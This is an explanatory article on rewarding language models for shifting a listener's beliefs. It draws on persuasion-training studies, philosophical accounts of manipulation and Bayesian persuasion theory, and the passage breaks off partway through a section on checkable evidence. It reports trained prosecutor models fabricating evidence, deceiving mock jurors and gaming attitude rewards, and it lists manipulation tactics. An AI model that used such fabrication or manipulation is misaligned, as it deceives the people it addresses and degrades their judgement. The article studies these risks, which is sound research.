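# When rewarding an AI for changing beliefs selects honest argument and when it selects manipulation

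## What it means to reward an agent for changing beliefs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn to persuade by trial and error. One model, the sender, writes messages to a listener, which may be a person or another model. The listener states its belief before and after the conversation, and the difference is turned into a number called the reward. Training then makes the sender more likely to write messages like those that earned high rewards. Because the reward depends only on the change in belief, the sender can earn it by giving good reasons, by making something up, or by wearing the listener down.

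It is an open question whether this kind of training tends to produce honest arguers or manipulators. The answer seems to depend a good deal on who is listening and what exactly the reward measures.

### The training loop

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reward one language model for changing another's beliefs about 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The sender plays the prosecutor and receives a list of evidence that the listener, who plays the juror, cannot see. The sender writes three messages, and after each one the juror replies and gives a probability that it would convict. The researchers start the juror at 0.5 to make it neutral, or at 0.1 to make it stubborn. The reward is the juror's last probability minus its first, plus a small bonus for following the required text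 format.

The sender's standard instructions in these trials include the sentence "Be honest about what you present," but the reward has no term for honesty. Apart from the formatting bonus, it is an outcome-only reward, meaning it depends only on the change in the listener and not on whether the claim is true or what methods the sender used.

Researchers sometimes give people the same incentive. In the experiments behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), human persuaders earned a dollar for every twenty percentage points they moved another participant's belief in the assigned direction, up to five dollars.

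### Belief shift and answer flip

The dollar scheme and the Old Bailey reward are both based on belief shift, which is the listener's final probability for a claim minus the starting probability. The main alternative is the answer flip, which is 1 if the listener's answer changes to the one the sender was arguing for and 0 otherwise. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) measures success with a kind of answer flip. A sender tries to talk a listener out of a fact and succeeds if the listener gives the false target answer, so every success misleads the listener.

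The two rewards can rank the same conversations in opposite order. Suppose a listener answers "yes" whenever its probability for a claim is above 0.5, and the sender is arguing for "yes":

| Conversation | Belief before | Belief after | Belief shift | Answer flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |

The flip reward gives nothing for Conversation A, which turned a near-certain opponent into someone almost undecided, but gives the full reward for Conversation B, which barely changed the listener's belief. A sender that learns from flips has most to gain from listeners who are already close to switching sides. One that learns from belief shift is also rewarded for making a firm opponent less certain (A) and a mild supporter more certain (C).

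Rewarding belief shift requires a number for the listener's belief. Wei and colleagues' juror states this number directly. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from the listener model's probabilities. After each turn, the method copies the conversation, asks the listener three yes/no questions in the copy (one is whether it feels more open to the proposal than before), and records the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" for each. It then discards the copy so that the sender never sees the questions. The average of the three differences, *B*, lies between −1 and +1, and the sender's reward for a turn is half the change in *B*.

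Added up over a conversation, the intermediate readings cancel:

(*B*₁ − *B*₀)/2 + (*B*₂ − *B*₁)/2 + … + (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁)/2 = (*B*ₜ − *B*₀)/2

The reward for belief shift is therefore spread over the conversation, and a longer conversation does not increase the total just by being longer. The reward is spread out because a single score at the end would give the sender very little information about which of its messages changed the belief. Liu and colleagues explain that they reward the change in belief rather than its level because rewarding the level would credit the sender for receptiveness it did not create.

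### How the number changes the sender

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, score and adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off at random. The thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many attempts it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. It can't control how fast the room warms up. For a language model, the action is writing a stretch of text, and in persuasion training the listener plays the role of the room. The model learns to write whatever changes the listener's beliefs, whether that is a careful inference or a confident tone, just as the thermostat learns behavior that suits the physics of the room.

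Several of the persuasion experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching models mathematics. The sender runs several conversations from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another. Each conversation's score, its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

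Suppose four conversations shift the same juror's belief by 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, which gives advantages of roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. Training makes the text of the fourth conversation more likely and the text of the first two less likely, and leaves the third alone.

GRPO compares the sender's attempts only with each other, so training can reinforce a way of arguing that is weak in absolute terms if it scores better than the sender's other attempts. Training also reinforces only what the sender actually tried. If an invented witness helped the fourth conversation get its 0.60, the sender becomes more likely to invent witnesses, but that habit gets no reinforcement in this round if no conversation contained one. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the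 sender changes, regardless of whether it becomes more honest or more manipulative.

Best-of-*k* selection takes less compute and leaves the sender unchanged. The sender drafts *k* messages, a reward model (a model trained on examples to predict a score) predicts how well each would do, and only the top-rated draft is sent. With *k* = 1 there is no selection. As *k* grows, the message sent tends to be more extreme in whatever qualities the reward model rates highly.

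Reward models are also central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In training from AI feedback, a model, rather than people, compares the answers.

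All these methods are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Liu and colleagues noticed that, in their own design, a sender rewarded only for improving the listener's attitude could keep making the listener feel better without ever asking for a decision. They therefore added a reward at the end of the conversation: +3 if the listener accepts the proposal, +1 if it accepts on a condition, −1 if it reaches no decision and −3 if it refuses.

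The term "reward hacking" presupposes a purpose, and developers often leave the purpose of rewarding persuasion vague. A sender that invents evidence to persuade jurors is hacking the reward if the developer wanted well-founded verdicts. If the developer only wanted convictions, the sender is doing what the reward was for, and any objection is to the developer's goal. Wei and colleagues treat their case as reward hacking because the objective rewarded belief change without specifying how it should come about.

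### Where such rewards arise

Some developers deliberately train models to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained by reinforcement learning to change the beliefs of one fixed listener model. *PersuaRL* (2026) presents an insurance sales agent trained with several rewards, one of which is another model's rating of how persuasive, engaging and effective at negotiating the agent's reply is. That rating rewards the agent for seeming persuasive to the rating model rather than for persuading the customer. Negotiation more generally also rewards changing beliefs, because a negotiator does well when the other side comes to think the offer is worth taking.

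Training can also reward a model for changing beliefs when nobody intended to build a persuader. A judge is a listener whose verdict serves as the training reward, such as a person who rates a chatbot's answers. Raters' approval follows an answer's quality fairly closely when they can check the answer, but when they can't, the reward depends on their belief that the answer is good, and a model can strengthen that belief without improving the answer. Debate uses the same kind of reward in a contest where two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner.

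Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained groups of models to read and revise one another's answers to mathematics problems and to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model's reward includes a share of the scores that the whole group's later answers receive, so a model can gain reward through its message's effect on the others. They also tested adding a bonus when the majority moves from a wrong answer to a right one after a model's message, and an equal penalty when the majority moves from right to wrong. This rewards influence, but it is not outcome-only, because whether a model gets the bonus or the penalty depends on which answer is right. It therefore requires a person or program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, without which it would become a bonus for swinging the majority in either direction.

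### The concern and the opposing hope

A juror in a trial over a stolen watch starts out assigning a probability of 0.1 to the defendant's guilt. In one conversation, the prosecutor cites a pawnbroker's testimony from the record that the defendant pawned the watch the next morning, and points out that the defendant has not explained how he got it. The juror ends at 0.6. In another conversation, the prosecutor says that a constable saw the defendant climbing out of the victim's window. The record mentions no constable, but the juror cannot see the record and again ends at 0.6. The reward is the change in the juror's probability, so both conversations earn 0.5 and training reinforces them equally.

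The constable is a fabrication, meaning a claim that the sender offers as evidence but that its available evidence does not support, whether or not the sender knows this. Real fabrications can be much less conspicuous. One example from the experiments of Wei and colleagues concerns the killing of Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804, during a local ghost scare. The sender told the court that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night. This sounds like a harmless gloss on the record, but the model that checked the transcripts marked it as unsupported.

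Jones and Bergen (2024) argue in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that reinforcement learning lets developers reward persuasion directly. The method has already produced systems that play Go better than the researchers who trained them, and it might also produce arguments that exploit gaps in people's vigilance in ways the developers don't understand. This would be manipulation, roughly defined as influence that deceives listeners or bypasses their reasoning, and it could arise without anyone asking for it.

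The opposing hope is that true claims are easier to argue for. Someone defending a true claim can point to real evidence that stays consistent under follow-up questions, whereas someone defending a false claim has to keep inventing details that fit what they have already said. If this difference is large enough, rewarding an agent for changing beliefs would favour honesty without anyone having to define it.

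Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compare two goals for debating models: convincing a judge whatever the truth, and cooperating so that the judge ends up right. They argue that a model that aims only at truth can just state the correct answer and has little incentive to explain it. A persuader has to construct arguments and anticipate objections, because a sceptical judge won't be convinced without reasons. This is a decent argument that persuasion training produces reasons, but a weaker one that the reasons will be true, since a judge who demands evidence but cannot check it also gives the model a motive to invent some.

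Whether the reward favors honest argument also depends on what the sender gets to choose. The truth advantage is how much more a listener moves when the sender argues for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose an honest case shifts the juror by 0.4 when the defendant is guilty and by 0.2 when he is innocent, while invented evidence shifts the juror by 0.5 either way. Honest argument then has a truth advantage of 0.2. But the prosecutor must always argue for guilt, so GRPO only compares different ways of arguing for that claim, and fabrication earns more in both trials, 0.5 against 0.4 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 against 0.2 when he is innocent. Honest argument is more likely to be selected if the sender can pick which claim to defend, or if the listener can check the evidence and invented evidence no longer persuades.

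The size of the truth advantage for actual listeners is unsettled even in simple cases. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that language models more readily abandon a right answer when their peers unanimously give a wrong one than abandon a wrong answer when their peers unanimously give the right one. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), however, reports that when at least one peer has the correct answer, models adopt correct answers from their peers more often than harmful ones.

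## How persuasion differs from manipulation

Two prosecutors each raise a juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.6, one with a pawnbroker's real testimony and the other with testimony from an invented constable. Most people would say that only the second manipulated the juror, but explaining why is hard. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the definitions they have proposed classify ordinary messages differently.

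AI researchers mostly use "persuasion" as a broad term that includes manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any attempt to shape a belief or action that the listener could in theory resist. The paper divides persuasion into manipulation and rational persuasion, which works through reasons, evidence and sound argument. It excludes coercion, which uses threats or incentives that the target can't reasonably refuse.

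Three invented messages help show where the definitions disagree. In each, a chatbot tries to convince Ruth, who has smoked for thirty years, of the true claim that she would be better off quitting.

- In the one-sided case, it lists real benefits of quitting and leaves out that many people gain weight and sleep badly for a while.
- In the fear appeal, it describes accurately, and in some detail, what dying of emphysema is like.
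- In the invented trial, it cites a study of 12,000 smokers in which those who quit lived nine years longer. Quitters do tend to live longer, but nobody ever ran this study.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which define it as bypassing people's reason, tricking them, or putting pressure on them.

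Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what people do without their thinking about it at all, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people think. None of the messages to Ruth does this. The message about the invented trial gives her a false premise, but she reasons well from it, since a study of that size with that result would be an excellent reason to quit.

A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes the fear appeal if the description tells Ruth nothing new. But as Noggle points out, it also includes graphic health warnings, which are not obviously manipulative, and dressing up for a job interview. One could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but would then have to say which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

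Massimo Renzo's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, accounts better for the invented trial. Renzo holds that a manipulator uses the target's own reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. One way of responding badly is to do the right thing for the wrong reason, as Ruth does when she quits because of a study that never took place.

Trickery accounts say that manipulation puts someone in a faulty state of mind, which can be a false belief, as in deception, but also misdirected attention or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. On these accounts, the invented trial is plainly manipulation, even though its conclusion is true. The fear appeal isn't manipulation as long as Ruth's fear is in proportion to the danger. The one-sided case is manipulation if she thinks the list is complete, because it then gives her a false idea of what the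 next few weeks will be like.

Defenders of this approach disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the state of mind as faulty, or whether its being faulty is enough. This matters for language models because they can produce false claims without recognising them as false. If the chatbot took the trial to be real, it made a mistake on the first view and manipulated Ruth on the second.

Neither approach helps much with nagging, which is hard to miss and needn't involve any false belief. Pressure accounts are designed for such cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, so the patient gives in while still unconvinced. None of the three messages to the smoker works like this, because emphysema is a consequence of smoking and not something the chatbot will inflict on her for disagreeing. The chatbot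 would be using this kind of pressure if it told her every evening how badly she was letting it down.

Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation, so manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Noggle suggests that both work by inducing a mistake, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement. Nagging may not work this way, since a parent who buys a child a phone to get some peace may be acting on sound judgement.

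### Hidden influence and careless influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Theirs is probably the most influential definition in writing on digital technology. By this definition, the fear appeal isn't manipulation, because everything about it is in the open. The one-sided case probably is, since Ruth knows the chatbot's goal but not what it left out. The invented trial is probably manipulation too, unless looking up the study counts as an easy way of finding out.

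In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies that much manipulation is overt. In one of his examples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel guilty. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she still cancels the trip.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt that the target sees through is not manipulation. Whether a car salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert the customer is, and teaching customers to be more alert would look like a complete remedy. Similarly, the same message from a trained sender would count as manipulation or not depending on how wary the listener is. Defenders could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, but Susser and his co-authors explicitly require the hiding to succeed.

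Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this "indifference" rather than carelessness, because manipulators are often extremely careful about everything else. Klenk doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong, and parents of small children do it all the time.

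On this account, classifying the messages requires knowing why the chatbot chose what to say. The one-sided list is manipulative if the chatbot picked those benefits only because they work, but not if it picked them to show Ruth the considerations that matter most to her. The same goes for the emphysema. The invented trial is harder to excuse, since a study that doesn't exist can't be a reason for anything. But a sender that believed the trial was real and wanted to show Ruth why she should quit would not be indifferent in Klenk's sense.

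Is it manipulation?

| Account | One-sided case | Fear appeal | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes, if it adds no information | No |
| Trickery | If Ruth takes the list as complete | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes, though some versions require the sender to know |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Probably | No | Yes, unless she could easily check |
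| Carelessness | Depends on why the sender chose it | Depends on why the sender chose it | Yes, unless the sender believed in the trial and offered it as a reason |

### What a reward for belief change selects

Klenk's account bears most directly on training. He interprets carelessness functionally rather than as an attitude, so the account can apply to a language model. The test is what explains the choice of method, whether or not anyone intended the result. His example is a video site's recommender, tuned to keep people watching. Whether someone has any reason to watch an extremist video plays no part in explaining why the recommender offers it to them.

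An outcome-only reward fits this description closely. GRPO weights each conversation by how far it shifted the listener compared with the sender's other attempts, whether or not the argument was sound. Klenk imagines a typical manipulator thinking, roughly, that they would have used this method even if it hadn't revealed any reasons. Similarly, the training algorithm would have reinforced an unsupported claim if that claim had shifted the listener further.

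The reward only partly explains what a sender writes. The sender's behaviour also depends on its earlier training, which may have included training for honesty, on its instructions, and often on a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Early in training, a sound argument may result more from these than from the reward. The reward presumably explains more of the sender's behaviour as training goes on.

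The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback is associated with greater indifference to truth, and that it makes paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, more frequent and more harmful.

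*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the problem to the reward, arguing that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. Truth therefore "carries no gradient", meaning that a more truthful answer doesn't score higher and training never pushes the model towards one. This seems too strong as a general claim, since truth usually does raise the score when raters can check the answer. A reward formula with no term for truth can still favour true answers if the listener favours them.

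A speaker can also care about truth while being indifferent to reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about recent crashes, all of them real. The speaker may care about getting every detail right, and so not be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but doesn't care whether the crashes are a good reason not to fly.

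An obvious reply to Klenk is that a method chosen because it works may work because it gives people good reasons. Klenk discusses such a case from Moti Gorin's work on manipulation, in which a politician offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively. This is hard to accept, because an honest politician might have told the voters exactly the same things.

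Separating what the politician does from what happens to the voters resolves some of the disagreement. Klenk says his definition covers only manipulative action and leaves open what makes someone a victim of manipulation. So the politician can act manipulatively without harming the voters, who have weighed some good arguments. Her indifference still matters, because she will drop the arguments as soon as frightening people works better.

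The functional reading creates a further difficulty. Imagine a listener that checks every claim, ignores tone and changes its belief only when it gets a real reason. A sender trained on this listener will learn to give reasons because they change the listener's belief. Revealing reasons is then arguably part of why the sender writes as it does, much as detecting light is part of why animals have eyes, even though natural selection has no goals. If so, an outcome-only reward doesn't make a sender manipulative by definition, and whether the sender is manipulative depends largely on what changes the listener's belief. Klenk accepts that his view needs sharpening and that it risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

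### Turning the accounts into tests

People who want to measure manipulation need something they can apply to a transcript or a training set-up. Carroll and colleagues propose looking at incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but find problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if it can raise its reward in training by changing their beliefs or behaviour. Rewarding a system for shifting beliefs creates this incentive by definition, even if the system only ever quotes the record. Testing for the incentive therefore can't distinguish honest argument from manipulation.

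Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a behaviour is part of a systematic pattern of pursuing an objective rather than an accident, without implying consciousness. An invented constable in one random draft early in training would be an accident. If training rewards that draft and the sender goes on to invent witnesses in trial after trial, the behaviour starts to look like intent. Some of the proposed tests depend on whether the system expected the action to do at least as well as the alternatives, which is hard to establish because nobody can easily determine what a language model expects.

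They lean towards treating covertness as a requirement for manipulation. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. The guilt-tripping father is hard to classify this way. His daughter knows what he is doing and doesn't like it, but "coercion" seems much too strong a word for it.

Deciding whether an influence is harmful requires comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise and judging which changes are bad. Treating all influence on beliefs as suspect would avoid that judgement, but a program that picks maths exercises to help students learn more would then be suspect too.

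El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by the features of the output, without requiring intent or covertness. An output is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in a way that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour and to degrade their decision-making. They call damage to decision-making "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm". For instance, someone might use good arguments to persuade a person to cook a child a nutritious meal, when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The meal causes outcome harm, but the persuasion involved no process harm.

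They then break persuasion down into mechanisms and rank these by risk of process harm, though they say the ordering "is not an exact science". Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as gaslighting are at the top, and personalisation is at the bottom. Cherry-picking, the closest match to Ruth's one-sided list, is in the middle. Fearmongering is near the top, but the term covers exaggerated or fabricated dangers, so an accurate account of emphysema wouldn't qualify. Such an account might still count as stimulating negative emotions, a broader category with the same rank.

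A later Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, bases the distinction on epistemic integrity. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and the listener's autonomy. To measure this, they have a language model read each reply and look for eight cues:

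- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, meaning attacks on some group or opponent
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Wei and colleagues use a much longer list in the Old Bailey experiments, with 42 tactics adapted from an earlier taxonomy. They class 31 as aligned, meaning acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. A model called a strategy auditor reads the conversation and records which tactics appear. Four of the misaligned tactics are "distortive": false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are "coercive": threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation.

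Some of these labels cover milder conduct than their names suggest. Belief coercion means telling the listener outright what probability or verdict to reach, as when a prosecutor writes "I urge you to update your belief". Real barristers say similar things to juries. Procedural manipulation includes misstating the burden of proof, which looks more like trickery than pressure. Because the auditor judges false information by the evidence the sender received, a historically accurate fact that the sender was not given would count as a fabrication.

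The tactics the taxonomy classes as acceptable include appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure, framing, exploiting confirmation bias, and priming. Priming, which the taxonomy describes as "often unconscious", is a very clear case of manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

The two research groups therefore classify the messages to Ruth differently. DeepMind lists appeals to fear as a manipulative cue, while Wei and colleagues list them as an acceptable tactic. Wei and colleagues count the invented trial as false information. The trial also fits DeepMind's definition of manipulation because it misrepresents information, but made-up evidence is not among DeepMind's eight cues. The same message could therefore be acceptable under one list and not the other, so any measure of how much a model manipulates, or any penalty based on such a list, depends on what the list includes.

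### Falsehood, deception and manipulation

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. Deception involves more than that, but researchers disagree about what. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition better suited to machines, the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A chatbot that believes a trial it invented is real, and repeatedly cites it to smokers because doing so works, deceives them under the second definition but not the first. Both groups treat deception as one kind of manipulation.

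To find out which fabrications the sender model could recognise, Wei and colleagues took claims that the auditor had marked as fabricated and asked the model whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the trial up to the moment before the claim, then had the judge interrupt with the question and demand a truthful answer. If the model said a claim was false but had used it anyway, they counted it as deception. If the model said it was true, they counted it as hallucination, meaning that the model had invented it unwittingly.

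Wei and colleagues found both kinds, and the models accepted more of the fabrications as true when back in the prosecutor's role. They suggest that the pressure of the role makes hallucination worse. That may be right, but a model playing a prosecutor might also stand by its story because the character would, so a wrong answer given in the role is weaker evidence of an honest mistake.

The plane crashes show that a speaker can deceive without saying anything false. The father's guilt trip shows that manipulation doesn't need deception, since he may be telling the truth about how worried he is. A fact-checker would catch the invented trial but miss the other two. A lie detector, if one worked, might catch the plane crashes but would miss the guilt trip, and it would also miss the invented trial whenever the chatbot believed the trial was real.

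### Why the size of a belief shift cannot reveal manipulation

These accounts disagree in some ways, but they all treat manipulation as a matter of how a belief changed or why the sender chose the method. A reward based only on outcomes therefore can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion when both produce the same change in belief. Let *f* be any rule that turns the juror's starting and final probabilities into a reward. The prosecutor with the pawnbroker and the prosecutor with the invented constable both earn *f*(0.1, 0.6). No choice of *f* can reward one more than the other, even if it is steeper, capped or limited to small shifts. Recording the juror's probability after every message doesn't help either if the two conversations produce the same series of readings.

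The evidence from people doesn't show that manipulation reliably produces larger belief shifts, so it doesn't support using the size of a shift as a warning sign. In their public-policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues told the model either to use manipulative cues or to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone. The cues appeared in 30.3% of its replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second, but they found no significant difference in how often participants' beliefs moved in the direction the model was promoting.

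Among the individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning others and casting doubt on the person's environment correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. Stubborn participants might also provoke more guilt-tripping, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

A reward can distinguish the two prosecutors only if it is based on more than the juror's probabilities, such as the text of the conversation or the evidence behind it. Knowing whether the defendant was guilty isn't enough, because he may be guilty in both trials. Similarly, Ruth ends up right about smoking but wrong about the study, so a reward based only on her belief about smoking would give the chatbot full reward.

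## When changing a listener's belief requires honesty

The two prosecutors earned the same reward because the juror believed the invented constable as readily as the real pawnbroker. A juror who could read the record, or who had met prosecutors like these before, would have treated the two prosecutors differently. Economists have studied what a sender gains from being honest with different kinds of listeners since at least the early 1980s. Much of what they found applies to trained senders when the same assumptions hold.

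### A listener whose belief cannot shift on average

A Bayesian listener updates its beliefs by the laws of probability and knows the sender's strategy, which is how often the sender would send each message if the defendant were guilty and how often if he were innocent. The listener doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty.

Suppose the listener starts with a probability *p* of guilt, its prior, and receives a message *s*. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as P(*s* | guilty) × *p* / P(*s*). To get the expected final belief, weight each possible message by its probability and add up:

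Σ P(*s*) × P(*s* | guilty) × *p* / P(*s*) = *p* × Σ P(*s* | guilty) = *p*

The P(*s*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all the messages given guilt add up to 1. The expected final belief therefore equals the prior, so the expected belief shift is zero whatever the sender does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) also proves that this is the only limit the listener's rationality places on the sender. For any spread of final beliefs that averages to the prior, some strategy will produce it.

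The average covers guilty and innocent defendants together. If the listener starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, a prosecutor who proves the truth every time raises that belief by 0.7 in 30% of trials and lowers it by 0.3 in the other 70%, for an average change of zero. The average is also zero for a prosecutor who says nothing, and for one who invents a witness in every trial, because a listener who knows this ignores the witnesses. Over many trials, all three earn the same average reward for belief shift, so training on that reward doesn't favor any of them.

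If a sender's average reward stays positive, either the listener is wrong about how the sender chooses its messages, or the listener's prior is too low for the cases it meets. The second can happen without dishonesty. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants are guilty and the juror always starts with a 0.1 probability of guilt, like the stubborn jurors in the Old Bailey experiments. A prosecutor who only proves the truth would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per trial. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence of deception by itself.

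### Selective evidence against a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example also involves a prosecutor. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gets an answer-flip reward of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses which tests to run, whom to call and what to ask the experts.

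With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with an investigation that settles every case she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it gives a "guilty" result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge calculates that a defendant with a "guilty" result has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, and convicts. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

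If she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times. When she uses it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, which is also 70. Nobody has lied to her and her probabilities are correct, but the evidence has not made her verdicts more accurate.

To find the best strategy in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's reward against the listener's final belief. Full disclosure gives the highest average reward if the curve is convex (bends upwards), and silence does if it is concave (bends downwards). The reward for belief shift is a straight line, so every strategy gives the same average reward. The flip reward is a step, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. By mixing final beliefs of 0 and 0.5, the prosecutor can get an average reward on the straight line from (0, 0) to the top of the step at (0.5,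 1). At a prior of *p*, the line's height is 2*p*, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3.

An answer-flip reward gives the sender an incentive to disclose selectively, even when the listener is perfectly rational. A belief-shift reward removes that incentive but gives the sender no reason to disclose everything.

The 60% conviction rate depends on what economists call commitment, which means that the judge knows how the investigation works and the prosecutor can't misreport the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to some settings where this roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Ordinary conversation has no such rule. If the prosecutor can say "guilty" whatever he finds, he will always say it, and a judge who knows this will ignore him and convict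 nobody.

60% is also the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get from a rational judge, whatever form of communication he uses. This limit may not hold if the judge is wrong about how the prosecutor behaves. Suppose she still thinks he says "guilty" in only 3/7 of innocent cases, but he now says it every time. She ends every trial with a 0.5 belief in guilt and convicts everyone, and her average belief shift is 0.2 instead of zero.

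Much the same can happen when a developer trains a sender against a frozen listener, a model that doesn't change during training. Even if the listener starts with an accurate idea of how the sender behaves, each round of training makes that idea more out of date.

### A listener that believes what it hears

A hypothetical juror triples its odds of guilt for every incriminating claim. Odds are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence, so a belief of 0.1 in guilt means odds of 1 to 9.

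| Claims heard | Odds of guilt | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |

An honest prosecutor with one genuine piece of evidence moves this juror from 0.1 to 0.25 and earns a reward of 0.15. A prosecutor who makes up six claims moves it to about 0.99 and earns 0.89. Neither reward formula helps much here, since the third made-up claim takes the juror past 0.5 and flips its answer.

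Tripling the odds of guilt is the right response to a claim if an honest prosecutor finds one of its kind in 60% of guilty cases and 20% of innocent ones. Each additional independent claim should triple the odds again. But if the prosecutor starts inventing a claim in half the cases where he has found none, the juror will hear one in 80% of guilty cases and 60% of innocent ones. The juror should then multiply the odds by only 4/3, which raises a 0.1 probability of guilt to about 0.13. If he invents a claim whenever he finds none, the juror will hear one in every case, so hearing it should not change the juror's belief.

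A Bayesian juror would make these corrections, but the credulous juror keeps tripling the odds. The credulous juror's arithmetic is right but its assumptions about the sender are wrong, so teaching a listener model to calculate probabilities more carefully wouldn't necessarily protect it.

### Checkable evidence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. The customer can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proves that if the customer always acts sensibly on what she hears, the salesman discloses everything that matters to her.

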